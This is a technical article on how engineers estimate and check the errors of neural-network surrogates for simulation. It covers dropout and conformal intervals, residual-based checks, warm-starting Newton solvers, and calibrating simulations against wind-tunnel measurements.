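Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of its units at each training step. Engineers usually disable dropout for predictions, but here they leave it on, run the same design through the network 20 or 50 times and take the standard deviation of the predictions. On the bumper beam, 50 passes gave a 95% band that contained the solver's result at every time step of all five held-out crashes. The band was 13 to 15 mm wide on average, compared with a peak displacement of about 180 mm. This error bar is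 useful and takes one training run instead of ten, but five crashes in a problem with two design variables are weak evidence, and a 95% band that contains every result may be wider than it needs to be.

A simple case shows what sets the width of a dropout band. Suppose the prediction is a sum of contributions c_i from the units in the last layer. Each unit drops out with probability p, and the rest are scaled up to compensate. The variance of the prediction is then

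p/(1 − p) × Σ c_i²

This formula doesn't include the distance from the training data or the size of past errors. With the same weights, raising the dropout rate p from 1% to 10% makes the band 3.3 times as wide. *Dflow-SUR* (2025), an airfoil design method, uses 1%. The bumper-beam network used concrete dropout, which learns a rate for each layer during training. That avoids an arbitrary choice, but the training objective still doesn't reward bands of the right width.

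Engineers can't calculate the error in drag from the error bars at separate points alone, because it also depends on how the errors are correlated. If a surface has 10,000 equal patches with independent errors, the total error is typically 100 times the error on one patch, but if all the patches share the same error, it is 10,000 times. Ensembles and dropout avoid this problem because each network or pass produces a complete flow field. Engineers can compute the drag from each field and use the spread of the results as the error estimate. They can do the same for the difference in drag between two wings, which they need to rank them.

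On a large set of car simulations, Tangsali and colleagues found that all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty where the errors were larger. The best method depended on the dataset and the purpose. Once rescaled on held-back data, the intervals for similar cars contained the solver's result about as often as they should. So checking the intervals against actual errors may matter more than which method a team picks.

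### Turning past errors into an interval

Split conformal prediction does this check in a way that comes with a proof. It works with any surrogate, however bad:

1. Set aside n simulated designs that play no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute the size of the surrogate's error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a hit rate of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
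5. Predict that the solver's result for a new design lies within that distance of the surrogate's prediction.

With 99 calibration designs and a 90% hit rate, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the interval uses the 90th smallest error. For a surrogate as accurate as SuperWing's, that error would be about 5 drag counts if the errors follow a bell curve. A new wing with a predicted drag of 250 counts would get an interval from 245 to 255.

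If the new design is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that it could equally well have been any of the 100, its unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ordered from smallest to largest. The error falls inside the interval if its rank is 90 or lower, so the chance of that is 90%.

High hit rates need many calibration runs. No finite interval is enough if k is larger than n, so a 90% interval needs at least 9 designs, a 99% interval needs 99 and a 99.9% interval needs 999. Each run for ShapeBench's combat aircraft takes 1.13 GPU-hours, so 9 runs take about 10 GPU-hours and 999 take more than 1,100. The compute needed is minor for screening at 90%, but substantial for anyone who wants to accept designs based on the surrogate's predictions alone.

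In the basic version, every design gets an interval of the same width. A common refinement divides each error by the ensemble's spread for that design before sorting, then multiplies the selected value by the new design's spread, so intervals are wider where the networks disagree more. If the spread predicts the error poorly, some intervals will be too wide and others too narrow, but the guarantee still holds.

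### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new designs. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, show that the hit rate a team gets from its own calibration set follows a known distribution, provided the cases are independent and the errors have no ties. With 99 calibration designs at the 90% level, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so one team may get 86% and another 94%. With 999 designs, it falls to about 1 point.

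The guarantee holds only on average over designs, which is the more serious limitation. Suppose 95% of wings are ordinary and 5% are unusual. A team looking for a new kind of wing cares mostly about the unusual ones. But 90% intervals could contain the solver's result for 94% of the ordinary wings and only 14% of the unusual ones, and still meet the guarantee.

When a surrogate predicts a whole field, calibration also depends on how much of the field the error band must contain. Some earlier methods pooled the points from all cases, so one badly wrong field could go unnoticed among many good ones. Others required the band to contain every point, so the worst point determined its width. Stent and Boullé take a middle course, in which a second network estimates the error at each point and calibration finds one factor by which to scale all the estimates. The resulting band contains the solver's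 field over, say, 95% of the domain in at least 90% of cases. That may be good enough for pressure on a wing, but it isn't for peak stress, because the one overloaded weld may be in the remaining 5%. For peak stress, an engineer should calibrate on the peak itself.

Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, guarantee a limit on the average error over the whole field, and extend it from the grid points to the continuous solution. They assume smooth solutions, an assumption that a shock wave strains. They also put a limit on the damage when new cases differ from the calibration cases:

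hit rate ≥ 1 − α − d_TV

The last term, d_TV, is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If an optimizer searches a region with almost no calibration designs, d_TV is close to 1 and the formula guarantees nothing.

### Designs that an optimizer picked

An optimizer breaks the guarantee even if it never leaves the region of the calibration designs. Among 10,000 random wings, about 1,000 have errors larger than the 90% interval allows, and the surrogate underestimates the drag of roughly half of those. Because of the optimizer's curse, the winner is likely to be one of these underestimated wings. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally good wings, the winner had about 12 counts more drag than predicted, while the interval allows for 5.

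Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested an artificial problem with one design variable. Intervals meant to contain the true value for 90% of candidates did so for only 41.6%. Every candidate lay outside the surrogate's training range, where Choi had deliberately made the surrogate too optimistic. The test therefore shows that coverage can fall far below the intended level, but it does not measure the typical shortfall.

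*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a repair for some cases. It uses the example of proteins, where a model trained on measured proteins helps to choose new ones. It calls the problem feedback covariate shift. "Covariate shift" means that the mix of designs changes while the right answer for any given design stays the same. The feedback arises because the training data shape the model that guides the search, and so affect the new mix.

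Their method gives each calibration design a weight:

v(x) = p_design(x) / p_train(x)

The numerator is the probability density with which the search proposes x, and the denominator is the density with which the original sampling produced it. Designs like those the search favours therefore count for more. Engineers add up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until they reach 90% of the total, instead of counting up to the 90th error. The total includes the new design's weight, and the method treats that design's error as infinite because it is unknown.

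Suppose the 99 calibration designs each have a weight of 1. If the new design also has a weight of 1, the interval uses the 90th smallest error, as before. If it has a weight of 5, the total weight is 104 and the interval uses the 94th smallest error. At a weight of 11 the interval uses the largest error, and above 11 it is infinitely wide. An infinite interval is useless for design, but the calibration set has too few comparable cases to support a finite one.

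Fannjiang and colleagues first tested this on fluorescent proteins, with 96 to 384 training examples and 2,000 trials per setting. The hit rate stayed close to the intended 90% and never went above 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. In a second test, on the shell proteins of a virus, the hit rate was again very close to 90%. But the intervals widened as they made the search favour high predictions more strongly, and at the strongest setting more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinite intervals.

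The estimate depends on knowing the probability densities of both the training designs and the new ones. In the fluorescent-protein test, the team could calculate both because it drew training proteins at random from a complete list and new ones with a probability proportional to e^(λ × prediction). The training density is also easy to calculate for a wing dataset sampled evenly within set ranges. Nobody can specify it for an archive like BMW's, which grew out of decades of engineers' decisions.

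The search density is usually harder to determine. CMA-ES draws its wings from a known distribution, but the team then keeps the best draws, which changes the probabilities. A gradient method that always starts from the same wing returns a single design, so the ratio has no finite value. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest estimating the density of a randomized search by repeating it many times. This is feasible when each search uses only the surrogate, but takes a great deal of computing time when the search includes solver runs.

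Choi simplifies by assuming that the search has the same exponential form as in the protein tests. In the artificial problem, where this assumption was correct, the weighted intervals contained the true value for 99% of candidates, and 16.7% of candidates passed. In practice the form is only approximate, so the proof no longer applies. Even when the assumption is correct, the proof covers a single new candidate, not the group that passes. *ConfHit* (2026), a related method for generating drug-like molecules, found that leaving out the weights could push the error rate above its target, especially when the target was strict.

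Fannjiang and colleagues recommended comparing interval widths to decide how hard to optimize. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this voids the guarantee, because the choice of search then also depends on the calibration data. They instead start with a method of proposing designs that is already known to be safe, and limit how much more likely the new search can be to propose any given design than the safe method is. They use data from the safe proposals to determine how far they can raise this limit while keeping the expected rate of violations, such as proteins that can't be produced, below a chosen level. This approach is better suited to a team that decides as it goes along, but it still requires explicit probabilities.

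### Sending suspicious designs to the solver

A team without those probabilities can decline to use the surrogate on designs where large errors seem likely. *SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022), a project with the aircraft maker Bombardier, was an early example for aircraft. Aircraft performance usually changes smoothly with the design, so if tiny changes to the inputs make a neural network's output jump, the network is probably wrong there. The researchers made small random changes to each design's 15 variables, recorded how much the output and its derivatives varied, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that accompanied large errors.

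The classifier flagged 91% of the outlying designs for maximum take-off weight, 93% for time to climb and 73% for the runway length needed at take-off, an average of about 85%. Sending the flagged designs to the solver reduced the surrogate's error by 12% to 47%. The whole job took between 2 and 13 minutes instead of almost three hours.

"Outlying" here means that the surrogate's error was unusually large, whether or not the design was unusual. Only about 22 of the 1,960 test designs were outliers for runway length, so the 73% is based on about 16 detections. The test designs also came from the same kind of sampling as the training designs, and no optimizer had searched for designs that the classifier would misjudge. WingBench's failure detectors did moderately well on ordinary wings but sometimes worse than guessing on optimized ones, which is a reason to expect the classifier to do worse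 on optimized designs too.

Ben Braiek and colleagues also tried Gaussian processes, whose standard deviations were no higher for the outliers than for other designs. That is a poor result for a method that many engineers use to estimate how wrong a prediction may be. A bad fit may partly explain it, since 41% of the test designs were outliers when the Gaussian process predicted time to climb.

### Sixty new simulations of glider wings

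*Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari, 2025) reports the most complete test, which combined an ensemble, conformal intervals and a limit on distance from the training data. The researchers ran Tornado, a vortex-lattice program, 150,000 times. They trained five networks on about half of the runs and used another 15,000 for calibration.

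A glider wing has to meet several requirements at once, so the team wanted intervals that hold for 14 outputs together. Separate 95% intervals don't achieve this. If the errors were independent, all 14 would hold only 49% of the time. The team instead divided each output's error by the ensemble's spread, plus a small minimum, and used the largest of the 14 ratios as the design's score. Another version calibrated separately for designs at different distances from the training data, which it measured as the average distance to the 20 nearest training points. The table shows how often all 14 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals:

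| Interval | Familiar designs | Deliberately extreme designs | New runs on selected wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread alone | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10 of 60 |
| Conformal, each output separately | 58.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| Conformal, all outputs together | 94.7% | 73.8% | 58 of 60 |
| The same, calibrated by distance | 95.0% | 91.1% | 58 of 60 |

The networks were very accurate, so the first row shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether error bars are reliable. Calibrating by distance recovered most of the lost coverage on extreme designs but made the intervals 55% wider.

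For the last column, the team generated 16,384 wing shapes and rejected the 18% that lay further from the training data than 95% of the calibration designs at one or more of three flight speeds. It then applied limits on lift, stability and loads, using the pessimistic end of each interval, and picked 20 wings with different trade-offs between drag, bending and directional stability. The team ran Tornado on each wing at the three speeds only after fixing that choice. All 60 runs met every limit. In the two misses, the drag coefficient was less than 2% above the top of its interval.

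These numbers are encouraging, and they come from designs that a search had selected. Fath Lipaei and colleagues rightly describe them as an empirical check, since the selected wings aren't exchangeable with the calibration set. Two misses in 60 runs would be compatible with a true hit rate of 89% even if the runs were independent, and these runs covered only 20 wings. The selection was also fairly mild, because the team filtered an evenly spread set of shapes. An optimizer that keeps adjusting its best design would exploit the surrogate's errors more. The training data were also much denser than they could be for an airliner wing in full CFD, because the problem had six shape variables and used a smooth, simple solver.

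### Errors that all the training simulations share

Every method so far compares the surrogate with itself, with its training designs or with further runs of the same solver, so none of them measures the solver's own error. Suppose the solver understates the drag of every wing by 20 counts, because of a coarse grid or model discrepancy. The networks learn the understated values, so the members of an ensemble agree on them. The 99 calibration errors don't include the 20 counts, since they are differences between the surrogate and the same solver. The wing with a predicted drag of 250 counts keeps its interval of 245 to 255, although its drag in flight would be about 270.

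In the glider study, Tornado produced the training data, the calibration data and the 60 final checks. Its drag figures leave out air friction on the wing, and none of the intervals accounts for it.

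## Checking a surrogate's prediction against the governing equations

Conformal intervals estimate the error on a new design from errors on other designs. If a surrogate predicts a whole flow or stress field, engineers can also check that prediction directly by putting it into the solver's equations and computing the residual. This takes little computation, but to estimate the size of the error from the residual, they have to solve another set of equations. If they repeat that step until it converges, they get the solver's own answer, usually sooner than if they had started without the surrogate.

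### What a drag figure leaves out

An engineer can check a predicted flow field against the governing equations, but not a predicted drag of 250 counts alone. Many different flows would produce that drag, and the number doesn't show whether any of them could occur around this wing. With the full field, the engineer can check that as much air flows out of each cell of the solver's mesh as flows in, and that momentum and energy balance too. The residual is the amount by which each of these balances is off. In stress analysis, the forces at each node of the mesh must balance in the same way. A solver computes the residual at every iteration, so computing it once for a surrogate's prediction takes a small fraction of the time of a full run.

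Checking a prediction against the governing equations requires the complete field, which rules out surrogates that predict only surface values, like SuperWing's. Engineers also need access to the solver's residual. Vallot, De Vuyst and colleagues, who worked with the tyre maker Michelin, say in *Learning features from Newton's algorithm* (2026) that most industrial solvers allow this, although they often expose little else.

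### Why a small residual can hide a large error

Write the solver's equations as R(U) = 0, where U lists the unknowns in every cell. Let U\* be the solution and Û the surrogate's prediction. The Jacobian J describes how much each residual changes when each unknown changes. If Û is close to U\*, then

0 = R(U\*) ≈ R(Û) + J (U\* − Û)

and so

U\* − Û ≈ −J⁻¹ R(Û)

The inverse Jacobian converts the residual into the error, and it magnifies some residuals far more than others. Take a row of 99 weights joined by 100 identical springs, with both ends of the row fixed. The residual at weight i is the unbalanced force

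r_i = k (u_{i−1} − 2u_i + u_{i+1}) + f_i

where k is the stiffness of a spring, u_i the weight's displacement and f_i the outside force on it. If a surrogate misplaces the weights by 1 mm in alternating directions, the unbalanced force on most of them is 4k. If its errors all point the same way and rise smoothly to 1 mm in the middle, the force is never more than about 0.001k. The peak error is the same, but the residual is about 4,000 times smaller. Mathematicians call a problem with such a large ratio badly conditioned.

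*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general lower bound on the worst-case error for a given residual. Let σ_min be the smallest singular value of J, which is the smallest residual that an error of size 1 can produce. For linear equations, there is always a field with a residual of size ε and an error of ε/σ_min. For nonlinear equations, the error can be at least half that when ε is small.

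In experiments by Jiang and colleagues on a two-dimensional turbulent flow, the method with the smallest residual was the least accurate of the three tested. It repeatedly adjusted its prediction to reduce the residual. Its mean squared residual ended up 25 times smaller than that of an ordinary Fourier neural operator, but its error was 21%, compared with 5% for the operator. A network that the team trained to use the residual to correct the predicted field had an error of 0.8%, although its residual was five times that of the residual-minimizing method. Reducing the residual can still help a great deal. When the team changed the viscosity, the residual-minimizing method had an error of 5%, compared with 35% for the ordinary operator.

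A large residual can also accompany a tiny error. *Astral* (2024) illustrates both failures with a curve that should be flat. A fine ripple hardly changes the curve's height but gives it large curvature, and so a large residual. A curve can also be far too high yet have zero residual at every sampled point, if the only violation is a kink between samples. The solver's own residual covers every cell, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it is still sensitive to ripples.

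The residual is more useful as a warning than as a measure of error. *NeuroForge* (2026), a method for neural CFD surrogates to check their own predictions, uses the residual to indicate how far to trust each prediction. After testing, it rejected reducing the residual as a way to correct the predicted field. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the residual, which saves solver runs because calibration needs no reference solutions. However, its guarantee covers only the residual, not the error in drag or stress that an engineer needs to know.

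### Where mathematicians can prove a bound

For some equations, there is a proven limit on the error. In a certified reduced-basis method, engineers run the full solver for a few well-chosen designs and approximate each new solution as a combination of those results. The error then satisfies

‖U\* − Û‖ ≤ ‖r‖_dual / α_LB

For a stress problem, the dual norm ‖r‖_dual is the most work the unbalanced forces could do on any deformation of size 1. It gives smooth imbalances more weight than zigzag ones, which removes much of the problem in the spring example. The coercivity constant α measures how strongly the structure resists its softest deformation, and α_LB is a computable lower bound on α.

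The tutorial *Basic Ideas and Tools for Projection-Based Model Reduction* (2019) uses this bound to choose which full solutions to include and to certify each new result. *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation* (2018) applies it to elasticity. *A numerically stable a posteriori error estimator for reduced basis approximations* (2014) points out that the time to compute the bound for a new design must not grow with the size of the full model, or the method loses its speed advantage.

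The bound can be correct but too loose to use. *A Least-Squares Finite Element Reduced Basis Method* (2020) calls it extremely pessimistic when α is small, as it often is. If a stress prediction is wrong by 1% but the bound is 50%, the engineer can't accept the part without another check.

Similar bounds exist for neural networks. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, treat the approximation as a black box and prove upper and lower bounds on its error. They bound the distance to the exact solution of the equations, which includes numerical error, whereas the reduced-basis bound covers only the distance to the full solver's result.

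Ernst and colleagues work out the details for linear problems such as heat conduction. Their theory requires that the equations have exactly one solution, that this solution vary smoothly with the inputs, and that the constants be known or estimated. It doesn't cover turbulent flow over a wing, because the equations for that flow are strongly nonlinear and can have several steady solutions.

### Solving for the error

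Without a proven bound, engineers can estimate the error by solving J e = −R(Û) for e. This is one linear problem, whereas a full nonlinear solution requires a whole series of them. Singh, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design*, prove that

average error of the estimate ≤ (γL/2) × average of (original error)²

where γ limits the size of the inverse Jacobian and L limits how fast the Jacobian changes. If γL/2 is 1, an original error of 10% leaves about 1% after the correction, and an error of 1% leaves 0.01%.

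Singh and colleagues used such estimates to train a second model that corrects the surrogate. They then used the corrected surrogate to optimize thermal breaks, components that reduce heat loss through a building's outer shell. The search took 18 minutes, excluding preparation, compared with 178 hours using the solver. The correction improved accuracy, but because it is also a prediction, the team no longer checked each new design against the equations.

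Adding e to the prediction is one step of Newton's method, which works well only near the solution. A prediction with a low average error may still not be near enough. *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of stretching a nearly incompressible material. The surrogate's error was about 0.3%, and its predicted shape looked right. But it predicted that the material at one spot would shrink to 40% of its original volume, when the true minimum was 80%. Newton's method failed at all seven loads when the team used conjugate gradients, a linear solver suited to very large problems. After they trained the surrogate further, penalizing wrong volume changes, Newton's method succeeded at six. On a three-dimensional problem with 6.4 million unknowns, the method with this extra training was up to 5.4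 times as fast as the usual approach of increasing the load gradually.

### Surrogate–Newton coupling

Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, apply Newton's method repeatedly to transonic flow. For an airfoil, their procedure is:

1. The surrogate predicts density, two velocity components, pressure and a turbulence variable in each of 25,536 cells.
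2. The solver takes this field as its starting state U₀ and computes the residual.
3. It solves J_k s_k = −R(U_k) approximately for a correction s_k.
4. It sets U_{k+1} = U_k + λ_k s_k, where λ_k is at most 1 and shortens steps that would go too far.
5. It stops when the residual is at most 10⁻⁸ of the residual for uniform flow, or when the time runs out.

"Krylov" refers to how the solver handles step 3. It builds the correction from products of J with chosen vectors v, and estimates each product by moving the field slightly in the direction v and measuring the change in the residual. The solver therefore never has to write out J, which would have more than 16 billion entries. It uses a rougher version of the method for the early iterations. If these stall, the surrogate can make one new prediction from the current field. The surrogate did this in 812 cases, which raised their convergence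 rate from 71% to 85%.

The test covered 16,399 flow cases on 3,405 airfoils that earlier optimizations had produced. Lei and colleagues measured each airfoil's average distance to its five nearest neighbours among the training set's supercritical airfoils, which are designed for transonic flight. For 99.6% of the tested airfoils, this distance exceeded the 99th percentile of the same distance within the training set.

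With solver time limited to 12 seconds per case, 96.75% of the cases converged. The median squared error of the field fell from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻¹², a reduction by a factor of about 1,600 before squaring. The 95th-percentile drag error fell from 47 counts to 0.024. In 200 cases that the team also ran from uniform flow, the median solver time was 5.8 times shorter when the solver started from the surrogate's field.

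A large drop in error is to be expected, because the reference is the same solver's converged answer, and two runs that solve the same equations to the same tolerance should agree. It is more impressive that Newton's method converged so often from predictions on unfamiliar shapes. But the flight conditions stayed within the training range, and every case in the benchmark already had a converged reference solution, so the 96.75% convergence rate excludes shapes on which the solver had failed. In WingBench, most of the wings that optimizers proposed received no score.

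Starting from the surrogate's fields sped up convergence because they were closer to the solution than conventional fields with similar residuals. Lei and colleagues found that partly converged fields from a conventional method had a median squared error 42 times as large. The median case converged in 1.8 seconds from the surrogate's fields, compared with 10.1 seconds from uniform flow. Starting from the nearest training airfoil's flow hardly helped, with a median of 9.2 seconds.

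A surrogate trained on only about 1,000 flow solutions achieved most of this gain, cutting the median to 2.9 seconds. If each training solution took 10.1 seconds to compute, that surrogate would save as much time as its data took to generate after about 1,400 evaluations. With the full dataset of nearly 100,000 solutions, this would take about 120,000 evaluations. A single CFD-driven optimization in the study used as much computing time as roughly 30,000 of these solutions, so even the time spent generating the full dataset could be recovered after about four optimizations.

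The method also worked on wings with about 3.5 million mesh cells. Of 1,085 cases, 1,081 reached a looser residual target of 10⁻⁶, and in 60 timed comparisons the median run took 89 seconds instead of 472.

### From judge to accelerator

With this coupling, the solver produces the drag figure, so the surrogate's errors mostly affect how long the calculation takes. An optimizer gains nothing from a shape whose drag the surrogate underestimates, because the solver corrects the underestimate. The optimizer can still exploit errors in the solver, such as those from a coarse mesh.

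Lei and colleagues tested this in a search for an airfoil with low drag at three transonic speeds. The surrogate's drag predictions were off by only 2.9 counts on average among the candidates they reviewed, but the designs found with the surrogate alone had 14 counts more drag than those from the coupled method. The surrogate also predicted that one airfoil would just meet the limit on pitching moment, the tendency to turn the nose up or down, but in CFD the airfoil slightly exceeded that limit.

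The team also tried correcting only the four most promising of the 32 new candidates in each generation. Drag here is relative to the method that corrects every candidate:

| How the search evaluates candidates | Average time | Drag of final designs in CFD |
|---|---|---|
| CFD from uniform flow | 14.1 hours | 0.3 counts higher |
| Surrogate, then correction of every candidate | 2.1 hours | – |
| Surrogate ranks, then correction of the best four | 0.82 hours | 2.7 counts higher |

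Correcting only four candidates makes the search 17.3 times as fast as CFD, and it means the surrogate is again used, to a limited extent, to judge designs. The surrogate screens the candidates, but only corrected designs can become parents of the next generation. Good airfoils that the surrogate wrongly rejected may explain some of the extra 2.7 counts. With only four runs per method, the 0.3-count difference is probably due to chance.

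A second search, for a drone to fly on Mars, took the surrogate much further from its training data. It predicted negative drag for one airfoil, which would mean the air pulled it forward. A bad prediction can still be a useful starting point, since all six coupled searches produced an acceptable design, while only four of six searches with the surrogate alone did. The coupled searches' average lift-to-drag ratio was 27.9, against 28.1 with CFD.

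Vallot and colleagues argue that a surrogate should only initialize the solver. That is a good rule for a design's final evaluation, but it seems too strict for screening, since the fastest of these searches used uncorrected predictions to discard most candidates. Correcting every prediction also limits the speedup. A factor of 5 or 6 is valuable, but a surrogate used alone can be thousands of times as fast as the solver.

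The speedup also depends on the solver and on what counts as converged. In *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (2026), Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit of Turkish Aerospace Industries used a different solver and counted a run as converged when lift, drag and pitching moment settled within 1% of their reference values. Starting from the surrogate's prediction typically cut iterations by a factor of two to four. They trained the surrogate on coarse meshes and used it to start runs on finer ones, so the computation saved made up for the computation spent on data and training after about four runs for one set of wings and 11 for an aircraft.

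### Cases without a reliable answer

In Lei's airfoil test, 533 cases didn't converge in time. As in WingBench, a missing answer doesn't mean the design is bad. Average residuals after correction were also higher for airfoils further from the training data, so novel designs are probably more likely to end without an answer. For the four wings that missed the target, the accuracy comparison used the surrogate's original prediction. A design team that did the same would be relying on the surrogate in the cases where the check had failed, so it should mark those designs as unresolved.

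A converged answer can also depend on the starting field. Zafar and colleagues found two flight conditions of a standard research aircraft in which runs started from the surrogate's fields approached a state with less lift, and more separated flow where the wing meets the body, than the ordinary run. Runs started from neighbouring CFD solutions did the same, so the network wasn't the only cause. A low residual doesn't show which state a real aircraft would be in. Near the onset of separation, engineers should start the solver from at least two fields and test further if the results disagree.

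The method as tested also needs a steady flow. When a wing shakes because its shock wave moves back and forth, no single field describes the flow, and the solver would have to compute it step by step through time. Crashes are also difficult, because the state of permanently bent metal depends on the whole history of the impact. *Neural-Initialized Newton* (2025) reports fewer Newton iterations at full solver accuracy for several stress problems, but only where the result doesn't depend on the order of the loads.

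Engineers can't compute a residual without knowing the governing equations. The equations are often unknown for surrogates trained directly on experiments, and engineers can then check the surrogate only with more experiments. The equations for Lei's airfoils are known, but they include a turbulence model. If that model puts the shock in the wrong place, the solver can reduce the residual to 10⁻⁸ and still return the wrong drag.

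## The gap between simulation and the physical object, and what digital twins can close

A surrogate inherits the errors in its training simulations. Engineers need physical measurements to find these errors, because neither a conformal interval nor a small residual will reveal them. With enough measurements, engineers can estimate the gap between simulation and reality and correct for it on similar objects. Whether the correction also works on a new design depends on what caused the gap.

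### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

In 2001 two statisticians, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method for correcting a simulation with measurements, and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Its basic equation is

y(x) = η s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y(x) is a measurement, and x is everything the engineers control, such as the design and the test speed. The simulation's result is s, and θ is the set of inputs that nobody can set or measure directly, such as the roughness of a surface. The scale factor η corrects errors that grow in proportion to the simulated value. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic error that remains, and ε is the measurement noise, which varies between repeats. δ includes the model discrepancy and the solver's numerical error, plus the surrogate error if s comes from a surrogate.

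Engineers usually represent δ by a Gaussian process fitted to past measurements. This works well on designs like the measured ones, but a small example shows how it can fail on others. Suppose a team simulates glider wings with a program that leaves out air friction, as Tornado does, and that friction really adds 6 newtons of drag per square metre of wing. The team has measured three wings, all with the same area, and the noise is negligible:

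| Wing | Area | Simulated drag | Measured drag | Simulation + 60 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m² | 40 N | 100 N | 100 N |
| B | 10 m² | 50 N | 110 N | 110 N |
| C | 10 m² | 60 N | 120 N | 120 N |
| New wing | 15 m² | 45 N | 135 N | 105 N |

With η equal to 1 and δ equal to 60 newtons, the correction fits the three old wings perfectly but is 30 newtons too low for the new wing. Measuring a hundred more wings of 10 square metres would only confirm the 60 newtons, because wings of the same area can't show how the discrepancy changes with area.

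A team that knew the missing drag was friction would make δ proportional to area and predict the correct 135 newtons. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites a more general result, that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gives biased estimates of θ when a simulation has a systematic discrepancy, and that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. Even knowing its form for the old wings wouldn't help if the air separated from the new wing and added a kind of drag that none of the old wings had.

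The equation has a second problem, which statisticians call identifiability. Suppose the program does include friction, but the amount depends on an unknown roughness θ. The team could attribute the missing 60 newtons entirely to roughness, entirely to a fixed δ, or equally to both. All three explanations fit the old wings equally well, but they predict 135, 105 and 120 newtons for the new wing.

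Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method predicts measurements more reliably than it finds the true parameters. This fits the example, where the team needs only the total drag to be right for a familiar wing, but for a larger wing also has to know how much of the drag grows with area.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, divide the discrepancy into an intrinsic part, which would remain even if θ had its true value, and a part caused by using the wrong θ. They applied their method to mirrors for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips. The method accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the training data, and did much better than existing methods.

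The data alone don't determine this division. Engineers have to specify the average intrinsic discrepancy over chosen sets of conditions, and Li and Xiong suggest zero if nothing better is known. In the glider example, assuming zero attributes the 60 newtons to roughness and gives the correct answer, 135. But if the 60 newtons came from the tunnel's mounting, which is the same for every wing, the correct answer would be 105 and the default would still give 135. Extrapolation can therefore succeed when engineers understand the physics behind the gap, but a good fit to old designs doesn't show that they do.

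### A surrogate compared with a wind tunnel

The gap between simulation and the physical object can matter even when the surrogate reproduces its solver almost perfectly. Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, tested this at the company Luminary AI on the Common Research Model, a public airliner shape from NASA. They trained a surrogate on about 2,300 simulations, and its R² against the solver was above 0.99 for lift, drag and pitching moment.

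They then compared the surrogate's surface pressures with wind-tunnel measurements made with pressure-sensitive paint. The paint's response to light depends on the air pressure, so cameras can record the pressure over most of a surface. The surrogate's pressures didn't match the measurements. The differences were largest near the point of lowest pressure and behind the shock, and they grew towards the wing tip.

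One likely reason is that the wing bends in the tunnel, while the simulations used its unloaded shape. Published measurements of this model put the movement at the tip at about 25 mm and the twist at about half a degree near cruise. Even a perfect solver could give results that differ from the tunnel measurements, because it would be calculating the air flow around a slightly different wing.

To correct the pressures, the team left the surrogate unchanged and trained a small network to turn its internal features into measured pressures. This network doesn't add a separate δ to the simulation, but it serves the same purpose. The tunnel data covered nine angles of attack at each of two speeds. The team trained on 14 of these 18 conditions and used the two at 1.5 degrees to monitor the training, which leaves the two at 3.0 degrees as the cleanest test:

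| Condition at 3.0° | Measured range of pressure coefficient | Average error after correction | R² after correction | R² from interpolating measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.70 | 2.82 | 0.065 | 0.966 | 0.874 |
| Mach 0.85 | 2.64 | 0.070 | 0.952 | 0.756 |

The pressure coefficient is the local pressure minus the surrounding air pressure, divided by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming flow. The last column shows the result of simply interpolating between the neighbouring measurements. Compared with that, the surrogate contributed a good deal, especially at the higher speed, where the shock moves quickly as the angle changes. The errors are under 3% of the measured range, but an accurate pressure field doesn't guarantee an accurate drag figure.

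### Where a model has been tested and where engineers use it

A model's validation domain is the set of designs and conditions for which engineers have compared it with measurements, and its application domain is the set for which they intend to use it. Good results in the validation domain are direct evidence about the application domain only where the two overlap.

The Luminary surrogate's simulations varied seven features of the aircraft's shape, including wing sweep from 25 to 37.5 degrees, but the paint measurements came from only one shape. An engineer who used the corrected surrogate to choose among all those wings would have wind-tunnel evidence for only one of them. Kulkarni and colleagues say they don't know whether the correction works on other shapes or outside the range of speeds they tested.

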